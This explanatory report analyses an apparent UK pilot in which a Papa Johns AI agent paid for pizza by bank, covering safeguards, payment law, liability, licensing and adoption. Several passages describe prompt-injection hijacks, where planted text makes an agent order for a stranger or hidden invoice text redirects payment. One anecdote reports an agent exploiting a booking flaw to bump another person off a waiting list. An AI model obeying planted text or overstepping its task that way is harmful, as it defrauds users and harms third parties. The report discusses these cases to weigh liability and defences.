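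If an attack gets through, the customer will probably first see an order or a payment they don't recognise. The shop then needs to stop the agent and find out what happened. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* suggests that companies may need a way to suspend an agent immediately, along with timestamped logs of what it read and produced and which payment it requested. Without such logs, the shop could not easily tell whether the agent had been hijacked or the customer had changed their mind.

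### A checklist for the checkout

A customer can check most of the important safeguards without knowing anything about language models. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which tests whether merchants' websites are ready for buyers' agents, says an agent has enough information to buy only if the full total, the cancellation or return terms, the delivery date and the exact version of the product are all clear from what the merchant has published. A person about to tap "yes" can apply the same standard to the information on the screen.

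The table applies that standard and the earlier remedies to the pizza pilot.

| What to look for | What good practice looks like | What is public about the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Basket and total before payment | Items, sizes, address, time and all charges appear on one screen, taken from the shop's records | Faisal reports that the group confirmed the order, but not what they saw |
| Confirmation of allergens | The screen repeats each allergy and checks it against every item | The customers gave dietary requirements; how the agent checked them is unpublished |
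| A single payment per order | Retrying never charges twice, and a second similar order prompts a question | Unpublished |
| A notice from the bank | The banking app reports each payment as it happens, so the customer doesn't depend on the agent's account of it | Unpublished |
| Easy cancellation | The customer can stop an order before the kitchen starts, and can separately cancel the mandate in the banking app | TrueLayer says the customer can cancel the mandate with the merchant or in the app; the rules for cancelling an order are unpublished |

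## Consent, licences and who bears a loss

When an order goes wrong, the loss could fall on the customer, Papa Johns, the bank or TrueLayer. Payment law determines whether the customer's bank must refund the money, and consumer law determines whether Papa Johns may keep it. A customer with no claim against the bank may therefore still have a strong claim against Papa Johns.

### When a payment counts as authorised

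The *Payment Services Regulations 2017* count a payment as authorised only when the person paying has agreed either to that particular payment or to a series it belongs to. The payer can give consent through the payee or a payment initiation provider, but it must follow the form and procedure agreed with their payment firm.

A mandate is consent to a series of payments. If a customer approved a mandate for Papa Johns in October, a November payment can count as authorised even though the customer did not approve that order in the banking app.

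The customer can withdraw consent to a series of payments at any time, which makes any later payment in the series unauthorised. If the customer cancelled the mandate and a fault let another pizza payment through a week later, the bank would have to refund it.

### When the bank must check who is paying

The same regulations require strong customer authentication when someone accesses their account online, starts an electronic payment or does anything else remotely that carries a risk of fraud. For an online payment, regulation 100 also says the authentication must be linked to a specific amount and payee. This works well at Papa Johns' ordinary Pay by Bank checkout, where nobody can reuse the customer's approval for a different sum.

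A mandate cannot work this way because the later amounts are unknown when the customer approves it. Later payments can skip the check only under an exemption. The technical standards that accompany the regulations contain several exemptions, and the one for payees the customer trusts fits a mandate with a fixed payee.

If a bank skips a check that the law requires, the customer bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently. But the law doesn't require the check where an exemption applies, so a customer can't win a refund just by pointing out that they never opened the banking app.

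### Refunds, deadlines and proof

The bank must refund an unauthorised payment in full by the end of the business day after it learns of it. A customer who reported one on Friday 27 November 2026 should have had the money back by the end of Monday 30 November. The bank can take longer only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and formally reports that suspicion. The customer must tell the bank without undue delay after noticing the payment, and no later than 13 months after the money left the account.

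The customer claims from the bank even if TrueLayer caused the problem. The bank pays the customer first and, if TrueLayer is liable, TrueLayer must then compensate the bank immediately on request.

If a means of payment is lost, stolen or misappropriated, the bank can sometimes make the customer bear up to £35 of the resulting loss, which would leave no refund on a £31.50 order. This rule does not apply to most purchases made at a distance, so it should rarely affect online shopping. Customers bear the whole loss if they acted fraudulently or were grossly negligent with their security details.

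If the customer denies authorising a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly and that no technical fault affected it. TrueLayer must prove the same for its part of the process. A record that someone used the mandate is not necessarily enough to show that the customer authorised the payment.

These rules deal better with payments made using a stolen password than with payments that result from an agent's mistake. TrueLayer could show that it received a request for £38.50 and passed on that amount, and the bank could show that it checked the limits. Neither would know what the customer had told the agent, because Papa Johns holds the record of the conversation. The regulations place the duty of proof on payment firms, so it doesn't apply to Papa Johns.

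### Why a mandate fits these rules less clearly than a tap

A customer who approves a single payment at the checkout agrees to pay one amount to one payee at one time. Under a mandate, the customer agrees to a series of payments, and a dispute is about whether a particular payment belongs to that series.

Suppose a mandate allows payments of up to £40 each to Papa Johns, and the agent orders pizzas the customer didn't want. The bank can argue that the customer consented, because the payee was correct and the amount was within the limit. The customer can answer that they agreed to pay for orders they placed, not for anything the software might request. The regulations don't settle which of them is right.

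Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* describes the same difficulty with a budget of £100 a month. A user who grants that budget hasn't specifically authorised any one purchase, so it is less clear what would count as an unauthorised one. Malcolm Dowden, an AI lawyer at the firm, quoted in its *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026), says liability can be decided only after establishing whether the agent exceeded its authority.

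The customer would have a much better argument if the set-up screen read "Papa Johns may take payment for orders you confirm" than if it read "Papa Johns may take payments up to £40". The companies have not published the wording they used in the pilot. A record of a one-tap confirmation would also help to settle disputes by showing what the customer agreed to buy, even though the bank never sees the confirmation.

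The regulations also let customers claim a refund for authorised payments that turn out larger than they could reasonably have expected. The customer has eight weeks to claim, and the bank has ten business days to pay or justify its refusal. But VRPs probably fall outside this right, because it covers payments "initiated by or through the payee", and elsewhere the regulations describe a payer as starting a payment through a payment initiation provider. Even if the right did apply, a customer who had chosen a £40 limit would struggle to show that £38.50 was more than they could reasonably have expected.

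### Five versions of the pizza order

The table shows how the rules would apply to an order through Papa Johns' own agent, using the illustrative price of £3.50 per pizza and limits of £40 per payment and £100 per month. In the first row, the payment limit is £50 instead, because with a £40 limit the bank would refuse to pay £42 for twelve pizzas. The answers are inferences from the rules, not court decisions.

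| What happens | Who probably bears the loss | Main rule | How clear the law is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent orders twelve pizzas instead of nine | Papa Johns, if the customer confirmed nine | Consumer law | Fairly clear for the shop, less so for the bank |
| A hijacked agent orders within the limit | Papa Johns, or possibly the bank if Papa Johns refuses | Consumer law, then the rules on consent | Unclear |
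| The bank pays more than the limit | The bank, or TrueLayer if it is liable | Refund of unauthorised payments | Clear |
| The pizzas never arrive | Papa Johns | Consumer Rights Act 2015 | Clear |
| A fraudster deceives the customer | The banks at each end, minus any excess | Fraud reimbursement scheme | Fairly clear if a person was deceived, unclear if only an agent was |

### Twelve pizzas instead of nine

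If the customer confirmed nine pizzas, Papa Johns had no right to charge for twelve. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a customer who receives too many goods can keep what they ordered and reject the rest, which would mean a refund of £10.50. If the group eats all twelve, it has to pay for them.

Papa Johns could not avoid this by blaming the software. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on 9 March 2026, says that a business is responsible if an agent it uses does something illegal, as it would be for an employee, even when another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer protection law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate customers.

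Three extra pizzas would not lead to a fine on that scale, but an agent that regularly added unwanted items to orders might attract the CMA's attention. According to the law firm RPC's summary, *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, the CMA expects businesses to disclose that they use an agent, train and test it properly, monitor it and fix problems promptly.

The customer's position is weaker if the confirmation screen showed twelve and they tapped "yes" without reading it. They could still argue that the agent misled them, for example by writing "nine" in the chat while putting twelve in the basket. In either case the bank would probably owe nothing, because £42 was within the £50 limit and the money went to the right company.

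The answer would be different if the agent acted for the buyer. Papa Johns would have received an order for twelve pizzas and delivered twelve, so the customer would probably have to pay unless the company behind the agent accepted responsibility. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, discussed this problem in a speech in July 2026. The person an agent acts for, called the principal, is normally legally responsible while the agent stays within its instructions, and the agent is responsible when it exceeds them. Since an AI agent is not a legal person, Bailey asked whether the principal is responsible for everything, as if the agent were just a tool. For a buyer's agent, the principal would usually be the customer.

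### A hijacked agent that stays within the limit

Suppose planted text makes Papa Johns' agent order eleven pizzas for £38.50 and send them to a stranger. Papa Johns should refund the payment, because the customer never agreed to buy the pizzas and Papa Johns has the money. The CMA's position on responsibility for agents supports this.

The case is harder if Papa Johns refuses a refund, perhaps because its records look like those of a normal order. The customer would then have to persuade the bank that the payment fell outside the mandate. If the bank agreed, it would have to refund £38.50 by the end of the next business day. It might not recover the money from TrueLayer, which could probably show that its own service worked correctly. The bank would then bear a loss caused by software it cannot inspect, so it has a reason to insist that the customer authorised the payment.

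Abbasova gives a more serious example in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published on 2 December by the Royal United Services Institute, a security think tank. A small business lets an agent pay invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text containing new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster. The bank can argue that the business authorised the payment by giving the agent authority to pay invoices. But permission to pay known suppliers at verified accounts is different from permission to choose who gets the money, and the payment rules don't specify which one a customer grants when setting up an agent.

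A fixed payee would prevent the fraud in Abbasova's example, so it makes theft harder and the legal question less important. This is a good reason to keep payees fixed until the law is clearer.

A customer who sees an order they don't recognise should report it and cancel the mandate, whatever the bank decides about the first payment. Cancelling withdraws their consent, so they are much better protected against further losses. The bank can also block a means of payment that it reasonably suspects someone is misusing. If it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access by a payment initiation provider, it can deny the provider access to the account, but it must report this to the FCA.

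### A payment above the limit

If the bank pays £42 under a mandate with a £40 maximum, the customer has the clearest claim of the five. They consented to a series of payments of up to £40 each, so this payment was unauthorised. The bank must refund the whole £42, not just the £2 above the limit, because the regulations refer to the amount of the unauthorised payment.

A customer who ordered twelve pizzas and ate them still owes Papa Johns the price after the refund, and will have to pay some other way. The refund matters more when the customer didn't want the order at all.

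The bank may be able to recover the money from TrueLayer, which should also have stopped the payment. The customer doesn't have to wait while the two firms work out who was at fault.

### Pizzas that never arrive

If the right amount reaches the right company but the food never arrives, the payment has still worked correctly, so the bank owes no refund under the payment regulations. This applies whether a person or an agent placed the order.

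Papa Johns owes the customer either the pizzas or the money. Under the Consumer Rights Act, goods remain at the seller's risk until the customer has them, so Papa Johns bears the loss if a driver loses the order. If delivery by a certain time was essential, as it would be for a lunch party, the customer can cancel a late order and get a refund. The law is clear but harder to enforce, because a bank payment doesn't come with the chargeback available to card customers.

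### A customer deceived by a fraudster

A fraudster can't collect money through a genuine Papa Johns mandate, because the payee is fixed. A more realistic fraud would be a fake pizza website that persuades the customer to pay by bank transfer. According to RUSI, fraudsters have already copied the website of the shoe brand Russell & Bromley, which went into administration in January 2026, and ChatGPT included some of the copies in its answers to shoppers.

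Someone who pays a site like this has consented to the payment, so the rules on unauthorised payments don't help. They may instead qualify for reimbursement under the UK's mandatory scheme for authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim sends the money themselves. The scheme began in October 2024 and covers cases in which a fraudster manipulates, deceives or persuades a consumer into paying someone they didn't intend to pay, or paying for something other than what they intended.

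The Payment Systems Regulator set these main conditions at the launch:

| Condition | What it means |
|---|---|
| Victims covered | Consumers, very small businesses and charities |
| Payments covered | Faster Payments and CHAPS transfers (CHAPS is used mainly for large sums) between UK accounts |
| Maximum refund | £85,000 per claim |
| Excess | The bank may deduct up to £100 per claim, but not from vulnerable customers |
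| Time to claim | 13 months from the last payment to the fraudster |
| Time to refund | Five business days, which the bank can pause while it gathers information |
| Main exclusions | The customer was involved in the fraud or, unless they were vulnerable, was grossly negligent |
| Who pays | The customer's bank and the one that received the money, half each |

Because of the excess, the scheme offers almost no protection for pizza orders. A bank that deducts the full £100 would refund nothing on a £31.50 order, while a customer who lost £600 on a fake laptop would get at least £500 back. The scheme also excludes ordinary disputes with genuine shops, so it wouldn't cover a real Papa Johns order that failed to arrive.

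The fraud scheme should apply when a fake site fools a person, even if a chatbot recommended the site. Its application is much less certain when a buyer's agent finds the fake site and pays by itself. RUSI notes that the definition refers to deceiving a consumer, and the rules don't explain what happens when the fraudster deceives only software. The buyer could be refused a refund under the payment regulations because the payment counts as authorised, and under the fraud scheme because no person was deceived. Pinsent Masons expects that the scheme will need extending to cover manipulated agents, and that regulators will have to decide whether a developer should pay when the weakness was in its software.

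### How US banks have dealt with the same problem

Some large US banks have tried to settle in their terms who bears a loss. Wells Fargo added a section on external AI agents to its online banking agreement, effective 24 November 2026, three days before TrueLayer announced the pizza pilot. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, a report on a Swedish business news site, says the updated agreement makes customers responsible for what their agents do in the account, including any mistakes the agents make. Colliander cites Wired for the claim that the agreement affects millions of customers.

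Under the section, as quoted in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), an agent's transactions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The quoted wording may not be exact, because Faisal's account of the pizza order conflicts with TrueLayer's on how customers approve payments, but the general meaning agrees with Colliander's report.

Citi's reported terms are stricter. In October, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reported that Citi doesn't allow outside agents to log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its digital banking platforms. Customers can still let some open banking firms read their account data. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (roughly, "Citibank: customers liable even if an AI agent is hacked, as it follows JPMorgan and PNC in changing its terms"; 송, 2026) says that the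 bank revised its online terms in November to treat everything an agent does as the customer's own act, which makes the customer liable for losses even if someone hacks the agent.

The two reports about Citi are compatible, since a bank can prohibit agents and still make customers liable if they use one. Bank of America's position seems more temporary. Albu reports that the bank is limiting agents' access while it develops procedures for deciding who is liable, and that it wants a person to approve money leaving an account.

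These terms would not fit the pizza pilot well, because they deal mainly with customers who give an outside agent access to their bank account. Papa Johns' agent had no banking password and worked through a licensed provider. A UK customer who gave an agent their password might also lose their protection, because the regulations require customers to take reasonable steps to keep it safe.

A UK bank would also find it harder to put every loss on the customer. The regulations generally prevent banks from contracting out of their duties to consumers, and customers must follow a bank's terms on using a means of payment only if those terms are objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate. A clause that made the customer bear the loss from a payment above the mandate's limit would probably fail. But customers and banks can agree on how consent works, so a UK bank could try to define every payment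 within the limits as one the customer consented to. The customer would then bear the loss in the hijacking case, where the law is least clear. US federal law also limits consumers' liability for unauthorised electronic transfers, so the American terms may not settle every dispute either.

A ban like Citi's would face other obstacles in the UK. A bank must treat a payment request from a licensed provider like one from the customer, unless it has objective reasons not to. The FCA's Consumer Duty also requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Freshfields (2026), another law firm, leaves open whether this duty obliges banks to accommodate agent payments if customers want them.

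### Who needs a licence

On 24 November, three days before the pilot was announced, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for companies that build or use agents in financial services. Stan (2026) explains in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that the important change comes when an agent stops giving information and starts acting, for example by moving money or arranging a loan. A company can't avoid needing a licence by calling itself a technology provider, because Parliament decides which activities require one.

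Papa Johns appears not to need a financial licence, because its agent sells pizza and TrueLayer asks the bank to pay. According to Buckingham Capital Consulting, an AI business can stay outside direct payment regulation if it supplies technology to a regulated firm and doesn't provide the payment service itself. Papa Johns is a customer of the regulated firm rather than its supplier, but its position also depends on which company provides the payment service.

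The table shows how the answer might change for other businesses. It is an interpretation of the published guidance, and a real company would need legal advice on the details.

| Business | What it does | Does it need a payments licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza chain with a licensed provider | Its agent takes the order, and the provider sends the payment request | Probably not |
| Shopping assistant with a licensed provider | Its agent chooses a shop, and the provider sends the payment request | Unclear; it depends on how much of the payment service the assistant's company provides |
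| Shopping assistant that connects to banks itself | Its agent starts payments from customers' accounts | Almost certainly |
| Shopping assistant that collects money first | It receives the customer's money and then pays the shop | Probably, and a licence only for payment initiation would not be enough, because such a provider may not hold the payer's money |

Adding a small feature to an agent could bring a retailer closer to regulation. Albu's report on the FCA page lists credit broking and financial promotions among the activities that may need authorisation. If a pizza agent offered to split a £31.50 order into instalments through a lender, Papa Johns would have to check whether it needed permission, even if TrueLayer still handled bank payments.

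The FCA holds licensed firms such as TrueLayer and the banks, and their senior managers, responsible for the AI systems they use, including those that another company supplies. Addleshaw Goddard points out a tension, because the person responsible for agent payments at a payment firm needs an appropriate level of control over systems whose appeal is that they act autonomously. Fixed limits and a required confirmation would make that control much easier to demonstrate.

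The FCA also wants firms to work out how they will recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has allowed it to do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liabilities this would create. Some of this will be difficult in open banking because it has no marker for agent payments.

On 30 November, O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reported that the FCA had outlined "good and poor practice" for firms and said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. The pizza mandate partly meets that standard because it limits spending and fixes the payee, but Papa Johns would have to set any limits on what the agent orders.

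### What may change

The Treasury opened its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) on 14 July 2026. It says that the 2017 regulations predate the development of AI and "may not fully facilitate the use of agentic AI". It asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating, but proposes no answer for agents.

The government has made firmer plans for authentication. It has committed to start removing the current requirements from the regulations so that the FCA can write rules that focus more on results. The requirement to link authentication to a specific amount, which suits a mandate poorly, could therefore change before the rules on who bears a loss.

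The Treasury also proposes a new right of access for VRPs. A bank might have to let a payment initiation provider register a customer's mandate for a series of payments. The bank could charge for this, except when customers move money between their own accounts. The right would make TrueLayer less dependent on each bank's willingness to take part, but it might cover only banks that offer current accounts, or only banks above a certain size. The Treasury does not propose letting the FCA force banks to join commercial schemes such as UKPI.

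Pinsent Masons suggests dividing authorisation into two stages. The customer would first authorise the agent to act within set limits, and each payment would then have to fall within them. The company that deploys the agent might take some responsibility at the second stage. This is sensible, but it would not solve the hijacking case if the only limits were £40 per payment and £100 per month, because the unwanted order would fall within them. Authorisation would also have to depend on what the customer asked for. The company that runs the agent is best placed to keep a record of that, so it would be fair to make it prove that the customer confirmed the order.

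Pinsent Masons considers other changes possible, including digital credentials that limit what an agent can do and for how long, a duty on shops to check an agent's authority, and a right for customers to pause or reverse the agent's actions. A right to reverse would suit a hotel booking better than a pizza that is already being cooked.

The Treasury's separate plan for AI in financial services gives "high" priority to a trust framework for agent payments. The plan calls for clear rules on accountability and disputes, a standard way to identify agents, and common technical standards for authentication. The Treasury expects industry to lead on the standards, with legislation where that would help.

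In the week before the consultation opened, the FCA published the Mills Review, a study by its executive director Sheldon Mills of how AI will change retail financial services. Mills recommended that the FCA review the boundary of what it regulates and adopt an "agentic supervisory model". The boundary review could matter most to companies that build shopping assistants, since they are the most likely to be unsure whether they need a licence. The Treasury is also asking whether the legal definition of a payment initiation service is still suitable.

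The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Linklaters. Later that month, PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported that the FCA intended to develop a framework covering agents' identity, the authority people delegate to them, accountability and how transactions take place. In November, the FCA announced an Agentic Policy Sprint, in which firms, policymakers and technology providers would work together, but it had not set a date for the sprint. The regulator was still preparing its approach when TrueLayer announced the pilot, and the 2017 regulations still governed the payment for the nine pizzas.

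## Whether it was a UK first, and how close it is to everyday use

TrueLayer's main claim is that the pizza order was the first Pay by Bank payment an AI agent had completed to a named UK retailer. It also says nobody had used Lloyds' or NatWest's VRP connections for an agent's payment before. The order was almost certainly not the first purchase by an AI agent in the UK, and TrueLayer doesn't say it was, since agents had already bought things with cards, including at least one card from a UK bank.

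### What the wording excludes

| Words in the claim | What they exclude |
|---|---|
| "AI agent" | Ordinary Pay by Bank orders, which Papa Johns customers had been placing since 2025 |
| "complete" | Purchases where the agent fills the basket and the customer then pays in the banking app |
| "Pay by Bank" | Card payments, including debit cards |
| "named" | Tests with an invented shop or an anonymous retailer |
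| "UK" | Payments to retailers abroad |
| "retailer" | Household bills, payments to friends and transfers between a customer's own accounts |
| Lloyds' and NatWest's VRP connections | VRPs from other banks, and single payments from accounts at these two |

Whether the pilot was a UK first depends partly on the word "complete". From April 2025, anyone with an agent that can operate a web browser could have told it to fill a basket on Papa Johns' website and choose Pay by Bank, then approved the payment in their own banking app. Somebody may well have done this without announcing it. TrueLayer could fairly say that the customer completed that payment, whereas in the pilot the agent's request was enough.

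The word "named" is odd because it allows for the possibility of an earlier payment to a retailer that nobody has identified. TrueLayer may have been thinking of its own work, since Russell wrote in July that the company was building agentic payments with several major merchants.

TrueLayer's announcement also makes the broader claim that the trial was the first time anyone had combined AI with linking a bank account through open banking. That is hard to reconcile with the company's own July prototype, which already combined the two.

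The announcement's summary for search engines calls the order the UK's first "cardless" agentic payment. But agents can pay without a card with stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of a currency such as the dollar. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the law firm's notes on a June discussion, says that x402, a standard that lets software request payments, had reportedly handled more than 150 million transactions. If an agent in the UK made any of them before the pizza order, the order was not the first cardless payment.

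The press mostly used the broader versions of the claim. Tech.eu's *Papa John's pizza order first UK cardless payment by AI agent* (2026) calls the payment "cardless". TechRadar's *This is possibly the last Black Friday as we know it* calls the order "a UK first" in which an agent paid "straight from a bank account". A debit card also takes money from a bank account, so a reader could easily conclude that no agent had ever bought anything in the UK. Dina is more careful, keeping the words "named UK retailer" and attributing the claim to TrueLayer.

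### Earlier purchases

Mastercard (2026) announced on 2 March that it and the Spanish bank Santander had completed "Europe's first live end-to-end payment executed by an AI agent". The agent bought a T-shirt in Spain, according to The Independent's *Santander and Mastercard complete live payment executed by AI agent* (2026). Wilkinson (2026), in *Santander And Mastercard Put AI Agents Into Payments*, adds that the payment took place in a controlled environment but used Santander's live systems.

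Three months later, on 2 June, the Dutch bank ING announced another purchase, which CX Network's *Europe ushers in machine customer era* calls a European first. A customer gave an AI assistant a date, a budget and the kind of experience they wanted, and the assistant suggested options. The customer chose tickets for the Royal Concertgebouw Orchestra and approved the purchase. The pizza order worked in much the same way, but the ING payment used Mastercard's system for agents. Within days, an agent in Finland had bought a coffee taster set.

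HSBC UK (2026) announced on 14 July that an agent had recently used one of its cards for a purchase on a live merchant website. Visa lists Barclays, Nationwide and both banks named in the pizza pilot, Lloyds Banking Group and NatWest, among the banks that have completed live card purchases by agents. FStech's *Visa partners with European banks and merchants for agentic commerce launch* lists the travel site lastminute.com and the retail group Frasers among the participating merchants. It is unclear when the Lloyds and NatWest purchases took place, so HSBC UK's purchase is the strongest evidence that agents in the UK paid by card before they paid from a bank account.

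| Announced | Purchase | Real money and goods? | Why it doesn't contradict TrueLayer's main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2026 | T-shirt, Spain | Apparently both, under controlled conditions | Card payment outside the UK |
| 2 June 2026 | Concert tickets, Netherlands | Apparently both | Outside the UK, through Mastercard |
| June 2026 | Coffee taster set, Finland | Apparently both | Outside the UK |
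| 14 July 2026 | Purchase with an HSBC UK card | Real payment; the item is unclear | Card payment |
| 22 July 2026 | TrueLayer's prototype | Unclear | A demonstration, with no named retailer |
| 27 November 2026 | Nine mini margheritas, UK | Apparently both, though the price is unpublished | This is the payment TrueLayer calls the first |

The prototype comes closest to contradicting TrueLayer's claim, because it used Pay by Bank inside an AI shopping agent. Russell calls it a completed transaction, which could mean a real purchase or a successful run with test money.

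In the week after the announcement, nobody appears to have publicly disputed TrueLayer's claim or independently checked it. Checking would be difficult because, without a marker for agent payments, a bank could not simply search its records for an earlier one. Other payment firms may have run pilots without announcing them. A rival with an earlier purchase would have had a good reason to dispute the claim, so the fact that none appears to have done so is weak evidence in TrueLayer's favour.

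The claim about the two banks' VRP connections is easier to believe. A provider needs a contract to take commercial VRPs, so Lloyds and NatWest probably knew which firms were using their connections and for what. The main claim is probably true too, but only if all its qualifiers are kept.

### How little one order can prove

Pizza Marketplace writes that the pilot "was deemed a success", without saying who judged it or by what measure. TrueLayer's announcement gives no failure rate, cost, number of customers or comparison with an ordinary checkout. TrueLayer may have shared more detailed results at the FCA's showcase.

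Even a very unreliable agent can succeed once. One that failed on 95% of orders would still complete one in 20. The table shows how many consecutive successes are needed to rule out various failure rates with 95% confidence, assuming each order is an independent and typical test.

| Orders in a row without a failure | Failure rate they rule out |
|---|---|
| 1 | Above 95% |
| 29 | Above about 10% |
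| 299 | Above about 1% |
| 2,995 | Above about 0.1% |

The failure rate is probably far below 95%, since VRPs and AI ordering both existed before the pilot. But a pizza chain would want to know whether it is nearer to 1% or 0.1%, because at 1,000 agent orders a day, those rates would mean ten failed orders a day or one.

Even 299 perfect orders would be weaker evidence than the table suggests if all the customers were like those in the pilot. Papa Johns, TrueLayer and the banks had agreed to work together, and at least some of the customers seem to have been from TrueLayer. Ordinary customers change their minds halfway through, lose their connection or try to link an account at a bank that doesn't take part. A better trial would randomly assign a few thousand ordinary customers to the agent or the normal checkout, then compare how many finished their order, how long it took and how many received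 the wrong food.

The trial should also measure the agent's running cost. Participants in the Clifford Chance discussion said an agent is worth deploying only if it generates more value than it costs to run, and doubted whether consumers would pay for one. On UK Finance's estimates, a commercial VRP saves a large merchant at most about 2.8p on a £31.50 order compared with a debit card, so a conversation that cost 3p to run would cost more than it saved. The agent would have to justify its cost in another way, such as by bringing in larger orders.

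Neely compares the pilot with the first commercial bitcoin purchase, which was of two Papa Johns pizzas in 2010. That purchase proved that people could buy things with bitcoin, yet most bitcoin turnover today is trading. The comparison is a little unfair to TrueLayer, since people already use Pay by Bank for ordinary shopping, but it is a good reminder that customers may not want to use a payment method again just because it worked once.

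### What shoppers say they would do

Surveys suggest that a large minority of UK shoppers like the idea. Hilali reports that 31% would let an agent shop for them and 56% were open to it for meal delivery, but gives no sample size, question wording or sponsor for the study. The figures are therefore weak evidence even of what people think.

The two numbers are also hard to reconcile, because more people seem willing to let an agent order their dinner than to let one shop at all. The 56% may have been asked only whether they were open to the idea, not whether they would do it. Or perhaps only the willing 31% were asked about meals, in which case about 17% of all shoppers were open to it. It is also unclear whether people imagined an agent that asks before paying, as in the pilot, or one that orders without asking.

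In Hilali's other figures, consumers are more cautious about buying than about browsing. According to the polling company YouGov, two-thirds of UK consumers trust AI to compare prices between shops, but only 43% trust it to suggest personalised deals. In another result, 58% of consumers said being able to cancel within 24 hours was essential. A pizzeria can't offer that the way a hotel can, because its customers eat their orders well before the 24 hours are up.

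Hilali also cites data from the software company Adobe, in which visits to retail sites from AI services grew by 138% in the year to May 2026. Those visitors were 54% more likely to buy than others. This is good evidence that people use AI to find products, but they still pay at the shop's own checkout. The data doesn't show how many would let an agent pay.

### What shoppers have done

Use of outside agents was tiny in autumn 2026. Uber's chief financial officer, Balaji Krishnamurthy, told analysts on 4 November that such agents had booked four rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries in the week of Halloween (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands*). Uber handled about 320 million rides and deliveries that week, so agents booked roughly one in 635,000.

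Other companies also reported few orders from AI agents. DoorDash, an American food delivery company, said on 29 October that agents had brought it "maybe several hundred orders in total". Airbnb takes nearly half a million bookings a day, and its chief executive, Brian Chesky, called the number from agents "very non-material".

The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 describes the limits of Uber's count in *AI 打车，拿到“大结果”了吗？* (2026) (roughly, "Did AI ride-hailing get its 'big result'?"). Uber did not publish how many people tried to book through an agent and gave up, so the four rides cannot be turned into a success rate. Some assistants also send the customer to Uber's own app to book and pay, so the number of purchases in which an agent made the payment could be lower than 504.

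More importantly, Uber counted only agents from other companies, while the agent in the pizza pilot belongs to the seller, Papa Johns. Sellers' own AI seems to be doing better. Uber Eats' Cart Assistance tool turns a handwritten list or a screenshot of a recipe into a full basket, and Uber says these baskets are about twice the average size. Some of that difference must come from people using the tool for orders that would be large anyway, such as a weekly grocery shop. Pizza Marketplace also reports that Jet's Pizza, an American chain, has passed 10 million AI purchases. AI may have taken those orders without making the payments, but the figure suggests that plenty of people are willing to order a pizza from a machine.

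In 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT, and Mastercard said at the time that its agent payments would work there. OpenAI had withdrawn the pilot by the time of the Clifford Chance discussion on 16 June 2026. Activity on x402 had also fallen considerably, which led participants to ask whether incentives had inflated the early numbers.

In December 2025, Visa reported hundreds of controlled purchases by AI agents and predicted that millions of consumers would use agents to complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season. Three companies' figures from early autumn don't show whether that happened, but they make the prediction look optimistic.

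### Why so few people do what they say they would

The simplest explanation is that existing apps are already fast. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said the median customer takes 50 seconds to order a ride and 90 seconds to order from Uber Eats. TechSpot's *Uber, DoorDash, and Airbnb reveal how few people are actually using AI* (2026) applies the second figure to reordering a favourite meal, which is probably the easiest case. A survey respondent can be open to using an agent and still find it quicker to tap "order again" than to describe a pizza.

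The set-up makes this worse for new users. If linking a bank account and choosing limits takes three minutes, and each later order through the agent saves 30 seconds, the customer recovers the set-up time only on the sixth order. Someone who buys pizza every two months would need a year. These times are illustrative, because nobody has published how long either step took in the pilot.

Trust is another obstacle. Michael Klein of Talkdesk, a company that sells customer service software, told Osmonbekov that consumers don't yet trust agents to make choices for them and want to know how agents use their data. TechSpot reports that an Australian asked an agent to book a gym class, and the agent exploited a weakness in the booking system to remove the person at the top of the waiting list and give its user the place. Incidents like this are unlikely to build trust, and people probably don't think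 of them when answering a survey question about letting an agent shop.

Some people also enjoy the tasks an agent would take over. Chesky said that 80% of travellers like researching their trips. This probably matters less for a takeaway, although customers may enjoy choosing their pizza toppings.

Part of the gap arises because the survey covered UK shoppers, whereas Uber's and DoorDash's figures cover their whole businesses. Two of the main personal agents, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, launched only on 8 and 29 September, so most people had had little time to try them. Muse topped the US App Store in October, so many people were interested in having an agent. Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb are also developing their own AI tools, which gives them some reason to play down other companies' tools. But even if agents placed ten times as many Uber orders, they would account for only about one in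 63,000.

### Where an agent could be worth using

An agent has a better chance with orders that take much longer than 90 seconds. DoorDash's demonstration of its own connection for agents uses an office lunch, according to 爱范儿. Colleagues discuss what they want in a chat, and the agent finds a restaurant, puts the order together and arranges delivery. This could spare one person the work of collecting everyone's choices.

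The Papa Johns order was also for a group. That made it a sensible choice for a pilot, but it may exaggerate how useful the agent would be to one person who always orders the same pizza. 爱范儿 points out that demonstrations of agents have featured takeaways, groceries and taxis for years, but few real orders have followed.

Neely expects agents run by merchants and banks to reach customers first, with independent agents growing more slowly because their users carry more of the liability. The usage figures fit this so far. Judging by them, TrueLayer's single-payee mandate also seems to suit the kind of agent more likely to reach customers first.

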